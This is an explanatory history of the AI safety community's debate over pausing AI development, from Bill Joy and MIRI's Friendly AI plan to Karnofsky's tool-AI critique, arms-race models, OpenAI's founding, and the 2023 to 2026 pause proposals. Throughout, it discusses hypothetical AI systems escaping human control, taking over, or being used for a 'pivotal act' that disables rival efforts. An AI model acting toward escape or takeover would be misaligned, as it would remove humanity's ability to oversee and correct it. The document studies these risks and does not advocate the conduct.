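# How calls for an AI pause arose within the AI safety community

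## What is an AI pause, and who makes up the AI safety community?

An AI pause is a halt to the development of AI systems above some level of capability, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. The first people to debate whether to call for one were mostly members of the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, bloggers, charities and donors working to reduce the risks of AI, above all the risk that very advanced AI could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. The network took shape after 2000. For about two decades most of its members tried to make advanced AI safe, and few proposed stopping it. Open arguments for slowing down became more common in 2022, and a public campaign followed in 2023. By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were endorsing a slower pace, and two members of the United States Congress had drafted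 a bill to ban the most powerful systems.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, uses the word in its petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, for AI that does much better than every human at essentially every mental task. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 defines it more broadly. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Because the second test concerns danger rather than breadth of ability, a fairly narrow system could meet it.

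Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what became the field's standard example of failure: a machine far more capable than its makers has the goal of making paperclips, and it turns everything within reach into them. The cause is not malice but that its makers gave it the wrong goal and could not take it back.

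Timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed human ability. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which may be fast or slow. The argument for a fast takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that it was starting to happen across the industry.

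Both estimates affect what a worried person would ask for. Someone who thinks human-level AI is fifty years away has little reason to stop research now. People who expect a fast takeoff cannot count on a clear warning, because a dangerous system might appear within weeks of one that looked harmless.

### Four different demands

People use "pause" loosely, for proposals that differ in what would stop and in what would let it start again.

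The mildest proposal is a slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in the speed of development short of a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again supported a slowdown but opposed a pause, proposing legal speed limits while calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

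In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter requesting a fixed-term pause. The signatories called on all labs (the organisations that build the most capable AI systems) to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. Labs and independent experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules. Because six months was a minimum, even this pause had no firm end date. Its scope was narrow, however. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on the market.

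Under a conditional pause, a developer keeps working but promises to stop if a certain condition is met. There are two kinds of condition, and one is based on what rivals do. For example, Stop The AI Race (2026), a protest group, asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit publicly to halting work on their most advanced models if every other lab in the world credibly did the same, with independent auditors to check. Campbell (2026) reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that dozens of people joined the group's march through San Francisco on 21 March.

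The trigger may instead be a sign of danger in the company's own models. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of September 2023 tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

It proved hard to tell whether such triggers had been met. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it recommended for the whole industry.

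The most demanding proposal is an indefinite ban. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) answered the six-month letter by calling for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exception for governments or armies. The Future of Life Institute's later statement, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates to October 2025, covers only superintelligence. It would allow the prohibition to be lifted once there is broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and under control, and strong public support. Since nobody can say when scientists would agree, or whether they ever would, the statement amounts to a ban rather than a long pause for planning purposes.

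One proposal can contain several of these. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and would pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying such systems.

News coverage tends to blur the differences. Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX (which owns the former xAI) and OpenAI, and the chair of Google DeepMind, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. None of them agreed to stop, and Berkowitz doubted whether they meant the same thing by "slow".

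### The groups

The oldest organisation in the field is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. Its stated purpose then was to create a friendly AI that could improve itself. The Future of Humanity Institute followed at the University of Oxford in 2005, with Bostrom as its director. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. The university closed the institute in 2024.

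Much of the community's conversation took place online. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started a blog, Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the basis for LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009. The forum is about how people reason and where their reasoning goes wrong, and its regulars are known as rationalists. AI risk was not its main topic at first, but it became an important place to discuss the subject.

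Effective altruism, which took its name in 2011, is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many first focused on global poverty, but some came to think that preventing human extinction mattered more. According to the chronology, the movement's ties to AI safety grew stronger in 2013. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily, but plenty of rationalists do not consider themselves effective altruists, and many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals.

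The movement's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, was somewhat separate from the rest of the movement and more interested in open letters and public appeals.

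Three labs matter most to this history. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, backed by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with several others who had recently left OpenAI.

People and money moved between these organizations. Paul Christiano left OpenAI around the same time as the Amodeis and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for much of the early work. Thiel seems to have made his last donation in the area in 2015, while Tallinn's giving rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, largely because the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had soared.

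The same few donors funded both research into the dangers of AI and companies building it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to the AI lab OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, the field's oldest research group. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a fund that supported AI safety projects, and people from FTX and its sister firm led a large investment in Anthropic. FTX and its fund collapsed that November.

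Many of the people who fear the technology now work inside those companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. That September, some lab employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, went further and endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill.

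### Main dates, 2000–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | *Wired* publishes "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in which the computer scientist Bill Joy argues for giving up some lines of research, advanced robotics among them |
| July 2000 | The Singularity Institute, later MIRI, begins work |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens in Oxford |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| 2010 | DeepMind begins in London |
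| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; the Future of Life Institute begins work |
| 2015 | OpenAI begins work |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy makes its grants to OpenAI and MIRI |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| November 2022 | FTX collapses; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Katja Grace publishes "Let's think about slowing down AI" |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause; Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite, worldwide halt |
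| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its responsible scaling policy |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy |
| March 2026 | Stop The AI Race marches for a conditional pause |
| July 2026 | Employees of leading AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
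| September 2026 | Four industry leaders endorse a slower pace; Sanders and Casar announce their bill |
| November 2026 | Amodei proposes legal speed limits and rejects a pause |

### What the record consists of

Most of the evidence for this history comes from forum posts, grant pages and participants' recollections, each of which has its own weakness.

Posts usually carry dates, so they are good evidence of what someone argued and when, but poor evidence of how many others agreed. They are also scattered across different sites. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* follows one long-standing participant, a computer engineer, across the Extropians (1997–2003) and SL4 (2002–2008) mailing lists and then LessWrong. Its compiler mainly counted threads that Dai began, and warned that this probably misses substantial posts elsewhere. Since even one person's writings are this hard to collect, failing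 to find an early call for a pause is only weak evidence that nobody made one.

The general chronology has its own bias. Its compilers tried to include the launch of every AI safety organisation and most of Open Philanthropy's grants in the field, but they included commentary after 2000 only if it was fairly notable or had changed the conversation somewhere. They would have left out an early post urging a halt if everyone had ignored it. Grant pages are reliable on sums and dates, but they give only the reasons the funder chose to publish. Some research never became public. MIRI, for example, adopted a policy of nondisclosure by default in late 2018.

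Recollections need the most care, because the people writing them were often parties to the dispute. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace wrote that people in AI safety usually responded to the idea of slowing down AI with "of course not" and then dropped the subject. She added that this was her own experience of a large community. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He may be right, but he runs one of the companies that would have had to stop, and an essay from 2026 cannot establish what he or anyone else was arguing three years earlier.

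## Why did the early field plan to build safe AI instead of stopping AI?

Between 2000 and 2015, the people most worried about advanced AI considered stopping it. Most of them decided that a halt would fail unless nearly everyone able to build the technology took part, which they thought impossible. They believed a small group would do more good by learning to build a safe machine before somebody else built an unsafe one. Nobody knew then how such a machine would work or how many people could build one, and much of the argument depended on guesses about that number.

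### Scientists who had held back before

In July 1974 a group of American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which involves splicing genes from one organism into another. They worried about creating bacteria with new antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer-causing viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment rules, with stronger barriers for riskier experiments. The American government issued similar guidelines the following year.

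The biologists could name the experiments they feared and the precautions that would satisfy them, so their pause was easy to define and had a way to end. Nobody in AI could yet name which experiments to pause or which precautions would be enough to resume them.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked for something much broader. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differ from nuclear weapons in that their products may be able to copy themselves and can be made with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He rejected a defensive shield, such as the nanotechnological immune system that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, because it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He also rejected escape into space, because colonists might take the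 danger with them. That left relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. International conventions followed, on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy said the United States reasoned that it was safer not to invent such weapons, because inventing them would take enormous effort but others could then copy them easily. This reasoning applies well to software. But the precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme in breach of it.

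Joy knew checking compliance would be hard. Nuclear inspectors could measure radioactivity, detect tests, and more or less separate military from commercial work. Companies would develop the new technologies for sale, so inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. He hoped scientists would help by adopting a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and reporting colleagues who broke it.

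*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an article on Extropy.org, soon called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had studied these questions for years. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, recorded two more substantial replies. The sociologist James Hughes argued that a ban would only move the research to other countries. He also thought biological weapons were a bad comparison, because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology and nobody could draw a clear line between safe and dangerous AI research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which meant banning particular dangerous applications while general work continued.

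Both men objected to giving up a whole field, and Sotala and Yampolskiy found that most writers agreed. But neither man wanted AI to go unregulated. Hughes favoured new state agencies and global cooperation to regulate it, much as governments had regulated earlier technologies.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In 2002 Bostrom suggested a way to act on such fears without abandoning whole fields. He called it differential technological progress, though it is now usually called differential technological development. As Sotala and Yampolskiy quote him, it means "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards posed by other technologies. The order in which technologies arrive matters because a vaccine, for example, does the most good if it comes before the engineered virus.

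Slowing things down is half of that definition, but people who worried about AI put most of their effort into the other half. To see why, suppose that a safe design needs forty more years of work at the present rate, and that somebody will build a dangerous AI in thirty. The gap would close if safety researchers worked a third faster, or if the rest of the world worked a quarter slower. A few new recruits might speed up a field of only a handful of people by that much, but slowing an industry spread over many countries, most of whose members see no problem, is far harder.

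In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that speeding up a good technology takes a local effort, while slowing a bad one takes a broad political majority and halting it usually takes everyone's cooperation. He advised people to ask how much they could really speed up or slow down technologies, and then to choose which ones they would like to see first.

Within a few years, some versions of the idea no longer included delay. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, recommended that progress on AI safety "outpace" progress on AI capability. Someone could follow that advice without slowing other AI research.

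The approach also requires people to know which technologies are dangerous, and when. Better communication networks, for instance, might give a hostile AI more machines to take over, or make those machines harder to attack. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author argued for investing in human-level AI early, while hardware was still primitive enough to keep progress gradual. This is an early form of the overhang argument: if people wait, unused computing power builds up, and whoever finally builds the AI can make it far more powerful almost at once.

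### The plan to build a Friendly AI first

The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, wanted to speed up the development of a specific kind of AI. In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features he thought would make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute still expected to do this by working out how to build a Friendly AI.

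Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter contains the fullest early explanation of why. He sorted ways of reducing a danger by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large body, such as a country's voters or the world's governments.
- A local strategy needs enough talent and money in one place to finish a particular task.

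Giving up AI altogether would require unanimous cooperation, so he considered it impossible. Slowing AI down would require the cooperation of a majority. He thought such strategies sometimes worked, but only with decades of effort, luck, and a public already willing to listen. One person devoting their whole life to it would not be enough. He thought raising a hundred million dollars for a research project would also be difficult, but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

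The comparison matters only if a local project could solve the problem, and his case that it could relied on a fast takeoff. He thought AI would probably make sharp jumps in intelligence. In one illustrative scenario, an AI goes from solving the protein folding problem to commanding molecular machinery in about a week, and laws and protests would come too late to affect it. The future would then depend on the goals of whichever AI first crossed the threshold. Humanity would have no second chance if those goals were bad, but an AI with good goals could protect people from any dangerous AI that came later. Somebody therefore had to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard.

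He declined to give narrow odds on a sharp jump in progress, but offered an argument that didn't depend on them. If progress turned out to be gradual, the technical work would still be useful, and people could switch to persuading most developers to build safely. But a plan designed for gradual progress would fail completely if the jump came.

This reasoning overlooks how long a political campaign takes. Yudkowsky himself estimated decades, so anyone who thought they might need a campaign later had a reason to start it early. If takeoff proved slow, a community that had done only technical work would have no political movement to turn to.

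He did consider waiting, for example by making people smarter first and leaving them to build AI, but he doubted that this could happen in time. He thought that scanning and upgrading a human brain would take more computing power than building an AI, and probably better brain science too, and he compared it to inflating a live bird to the size of a Boeing 747. He was open to changing his mind, and wrote that he might change jobs if somebody found an easier and safer way to enhance people. He also called the idea that the only defence against a hostile AI is never to build it "excellent advice", but he didn't think everyone would follow it.

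MIRI's researchers later used the term "pivotal act" for a single action, taken with a powerful AI, that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. By about 2016 they were shifting their focus from an AI that would look after humanity's whole future to a more limited one that could carry out such an act. Yudkowsky's best-known example, which he said was not the real plan, is building a machine that destroys the world's most powerful computer chips.

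The plan to build safe AI also included stopping AI. One group would build safe AI first and use it to stop everyone else from building their own, without a treaty or their consent. A government that learned of such a plan and believed it could work would have good reason to start its own project.

### Critics who wanted a different kind of AI

The most thorough early criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Karnofsky was later a central figure in Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

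Karnofsky supposed that the institute had built a superintelligent AI and had a formal argument that it was Friendly, which a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. Even then, he put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if somebody switched the AI on. He warned that the argument might contain a mistake or prove the wrong thing, and that the AI might have a flawed picture of the world that nobody noticed until it had changed a great deal. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where experts still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

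People close to the institute agreed that testing was impossible, but concluded that researchers would have to predict the future and plan for it. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a LessWrong series on strategy that counted forming a Friendly AI team among the options, pointed out that nobody can "try" several intelligence explosions to see which works best. Karnofsky preferred to look for a kind of AI that people could test.

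Karnofsky called this kind of system tool AI and gave Google Maps as his example. The program compares possible routes, scores them and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the highest-scoring action. In most existing software, calculating and acting are separate steps, so a programmer can leave out the acting. Karnofsky thought that even a superhuman AI could work like this and then help people solve the Friendliness problem, with experiments at each stage.

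Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier post that a machine needs goals even to answer questions, because it has to decide what to think about and what information to look for. Karnofsky found this vague, since ordinary programs seem to answer questions without goals. Other defenders of the institute told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. He replied that people reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, because it would slow them down. He thought the right response to that danger would be "security measures aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs".

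That is as close as his essay comes to a case for restraint, and he did not develop it. Customer demand is also a reason to expect agents, and a more ordinary one than a hunger for power. Customers who have to approve every step will often pay for a program that can go ahead without asking.

His last main objection was that the institute's story depended on too many particular things happening in order. Specialised tools might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also doubted the organisation itself, because it had few impressive endorsements, he saw little evidence for its belief that its people were unusually rational, and it had lost $118,803 of its $541,080 budget to theft in 2009. He concluded that its work would probably have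 no effect, and that any effect it did have would increase the danger. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put money aside for other groups. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing.

In October 2013 Karnofsky returned to the subject with two younger researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, the future head of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of their meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Yudkowsky began by saying that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

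People who were around at the time still dispute whether MIRI itself meant to build the AI. Karnofsky had written in 2012 that it was seeking to do so. Yudkowsky is less definite in the transcript. He told the visitors that the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement", but that the builders would have to share his level of concern and design for safety from the beginning. He had little hope that, thirty years later, he could hand a careless project a set of results that would make its AI safe. This suggests that MIRI wanted a careful project to finish first but had not decided who would run it.

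The visitors' first objections were about method. Steinhardt doubted that developers had to build safety in from the start, and suggested that with enough technical research they could add it later. Amodei imagined that within ten or twenty years Google might build a broad visual system using statistical methods that nobody could fully inspect. He asked whether putting that system inside a Friendly AI would already be dangerous. Yudkowsky was not very worried about a vision system, which only forms beliefs about the world. He was much more pessimistic about trying to impose a safe design on a finished AI that had been built without regard for safety.

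This technical question affected whom safety researchers should work with. If safety has to come first, the researchers at big companies are competitors whom a careful team must beat, but if people can add it later, they are potential collaborators.

### What people said for restraint

Proposals for regulating or banning AI were in print by July 2013, when Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* first appeared as a technical report. A journal published it at the end of 2014. The survey divided proposals for responding to the risk into changes to society, external limits on what an AI can do, and designs that make an AI safe from within.

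Sotala and Yampolskiy's journal article devotes about one of its thirty-three pages to relinquishment, meaning giving up AI development. They traced the idea back to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who wanted an immediate "war to the death" against machines. More recently, Weng and colleagues had considered banning human-level AI, either permanently or until society found a way to reconcile human and robot values. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful computer chips and destroy existing ones, though he later decided that this could not work. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider relinquishment viable because they knew of no general-purpose technology like AI that humanity had given up for good, and saw no theoretical reason to expect that to change.

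They viewed regulation more favorably, and some of the proposals they classed as regulation look very much like a pause. Wilson had proposed a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research, such as AI, gave a "reasonable level of concern". If the experts agreed that it did, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid projects that put human survival at undue risk.

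Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged in their survey that one country's refusal to regulate AI could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody had found a clear boundary between narrow and general AI. Goertzel and his co-author thought governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement impressive enough to convince the public, and that human-level AI might then arrive before diplomats had finished negotiating. Sotala and Yampolskiy still generally supported regulation, because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes.

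One proposal in the survey bears on Yudkowsky's claim that a halt requires everybody. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that steadily improving computer chips depends on a small number of very expensive factories, which nobody could build in secret and governments could easily regulate. If dangerous AI needs the best chips, a few governments cooperating might be enough to stop it. But if a clever programmer can build it on ordinary computers, Yudkowsky was right and some people would evade any ban. Several authors in the survey expected AI to be much easier to hide than a nuclear programme. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that leading research tends to need large investments, which somebody might notice, but in 2014 neither side could prove its case.

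People at the Singularity Institute worked on arms races too. Shulman (2011) argued that competition would push countries to give their AIs more computing power and more freedom, until the machines worked too fast for humans to supervise. The countries most optimistic or careless about the danger would tend to take the lead. He also asked whether international agreements like those for nuclear weapons could restrain such a race. In other work that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, he was moderately hopeful, because the threat might frighten leaders into cooperating more than usual, and AI inspectors could check that a country was keeping a treaty without revealing its other secrets.

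Two years later, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expressed the worry as a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down, and the winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

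If all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*, the runner-up can overtake a leader that chooses precautions *s* only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. It will do so if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), its expected score from letting the leader win. That happens when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader sets its precautions no higher than *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader sets its precautions at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take full precautions without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

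This is an argument for cooperation, but no team in the model can choose not to build AI. There can only be fewer teams, friendlier teams, or teams that know less about each other.

In December 2013 Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, made a more political argument in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He expected governments to end up controlling AI, since no competent military would leave something so important to Google or Facebook. He thought hostility between governments would encourage each to take risks and to treat AI as a weapon. His remedies included better treaties, better ways to verify them and, in the long run, some form of global government. He added that once governments understood the problem, they might be able to impose moratoria on private developers.

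He was not confident. He cited the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who had found in 1986 that no agreement had ever prevented a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to make. He also repeated the philosopher David Chalmers's account of discussing these questions with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent superhuman AI, because another country would then probably build it first.

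Tomasik also worried, already in the LessWrong version, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, that talking openly about an arms race might start one. He thought the risk was small because films had made the basic idea familiar and governments would need to understand the technology before they could agree on how to restrict it. But anyone who took the worry more seriously would have had a reason to avoid talking about pauses too.

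In the end he suspected that "more direct MIRI-type research has higher expected value" than work on international cooperation, which he recommended mainly to donors who did not want to fund MIRI. People who have since searched the forums for early support for a pause have found little that comes closer than this essay. Wilson's treaty, which the survey included, does come closer.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a race would make teams skimp on safety and keep them from sharing what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik later added a comment on the book to his essay, observing that rivals would also stop sharing what they learned about making AI more powerful, so the overall effect was unclear. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares the race to a tragedy of the commons, in which each competitor gains by neglecting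 safety while everyone shares the risk.

Bostrom proposed that developers collaborate, preferably from an early stage, and commit to using superintelligence for the good of all humanity. He did not expect to prevent superintelligence, because he thought people would eventually develop every important capability within their reach as long as research continued somewhere. He argued for coordination to influence who built superintelligence and how carefully, and he saw delay as one way to make developments happen in the right order.

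### DeepMind's first investors

While these arguments went on, people around the Singularity Institute helped DeepMind raise money. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Through the summit they met Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute, whose investment firm became one of DeepMind's first backers.

The evidence for this is mostly later testimony. Hassabis has told interviewers that he went to the conference hoping to meet Thiel and caught his attention at a party by talking about chess. The New York Times reporter Cade Metz credits Yudkowsky with introducing them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded, but Altman had no part in the events and was needling a critic of his own company. The meeting seems well established, since Hassabis describes it himself,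 but how much Yudkowsky did to arrange it is less certain.

Documents from the time help explain how a conference about the dangers of AI could also help someone build it. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, another donor to the institute, praised the Summit as a place to spread the institute's ideas. A year later, Karnofsky noted that Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fit poorly with the institute's fears, and wondered whether Thiel supported the institute for the sake of the Summit.

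Legg took the danger seriously. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that he proposed an organisation that would fund teams working on safe AI as a venture capitalist would, backing the promising ones and dropping those that made no progress. Legg may have looked like a good person to help to people who believed that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did. He and Hassabis might have found the money elsewhere, so DeepMind might have existed without the institute's introduction.

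## Why did Open Philanthropy fund OpenAI, and who objected?

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 mainly so that Holden Karnofsky could join its board and argue for safety from the inside. Critics objected that OpenAI was making an AI race more likely, and one thought the grant looked like nepotism because Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers. The two sides disagreed about who should build advanced AI and how carefully, but none of the best-known critics asked anyone to stop building it.

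### A rival to DeepMind

By 2015 many people who worried about superhuman AI expected Google's DeepMind to build it first. The blogger Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, traced OpenAI's founding to a conversation between Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis at Musk's rocket factory. Musk said he wanted a colony on Mars partly as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis answered that the AI would follow people there. The story probably oversimplifies OpenAI's origins, but it fits what the founders said in public.

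OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015. Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that its AI would be "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google". Musk told Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether sharing the AI would also help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and that their AIs would together contain the bad ones. But if there were a single all-powerful AI, he said, nobody could resist it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

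The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quoted this interview on his blog, Slate Star Codex, within a week and disagreed with it. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he set aside Dr. Evil and imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI advances.

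This argument depends on a fast takeoff and an AI that is hard to control, and Alexander gave reasons to expect both. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but humans had nuclear weapons only tens of thousands of years later. He thought that once researchers could build an AI as clever as a cow, reaching superhuman intelligence might be largely a matter of simulating more neurons. Researchers would then learn little about the superhuman AI from testing the cow-level one.

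Alexander accepted that openness made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. Even then he doubted it was needed, because governments tend to break up companies that grow too powerful. A company could escape this only if its AI became stronger than the American military before anyone noticed. That would be a fast takeoff, in which giving everybody the designs is most dangerous. This is the best argument in the essay, though Alexander was rather quick to dismiss the possibility of Google ruling the world.

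At least one of OpenAI's founders privately agreed with much of this. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced a message in which Ilya Sutskever accepted that publishing everything would help somebody unscrupulous if takeoff was fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. Sutskever thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but he still favoured sharing everything in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment. By early 2017, OpenAI also said on its website that it expected to create formal procedures for keeping some technologies private.

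Not all safety researchers agreed with Alexander. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that the community disagreed about openness and that many people had good reason to fear a concentration of power. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) expected openness to do mostly good in the short term. He thought its long-term value might depend on whether one wanted to benefit people alive now or to count all future generations equally.

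Alexander had also talked to people in the field and got the impression that competition was heating up. He suspected that OpenAI was a desperate gamble by worried people who could not otherwise keep up. He feared that humanity would blunder into extinction because "cooperation problems are too hard for us". He did not propose that anyone try to stop the race, but he hoped that OpenAI's leaders knew what they were doing and would not publish everything too quickly.

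### The 2017 grant

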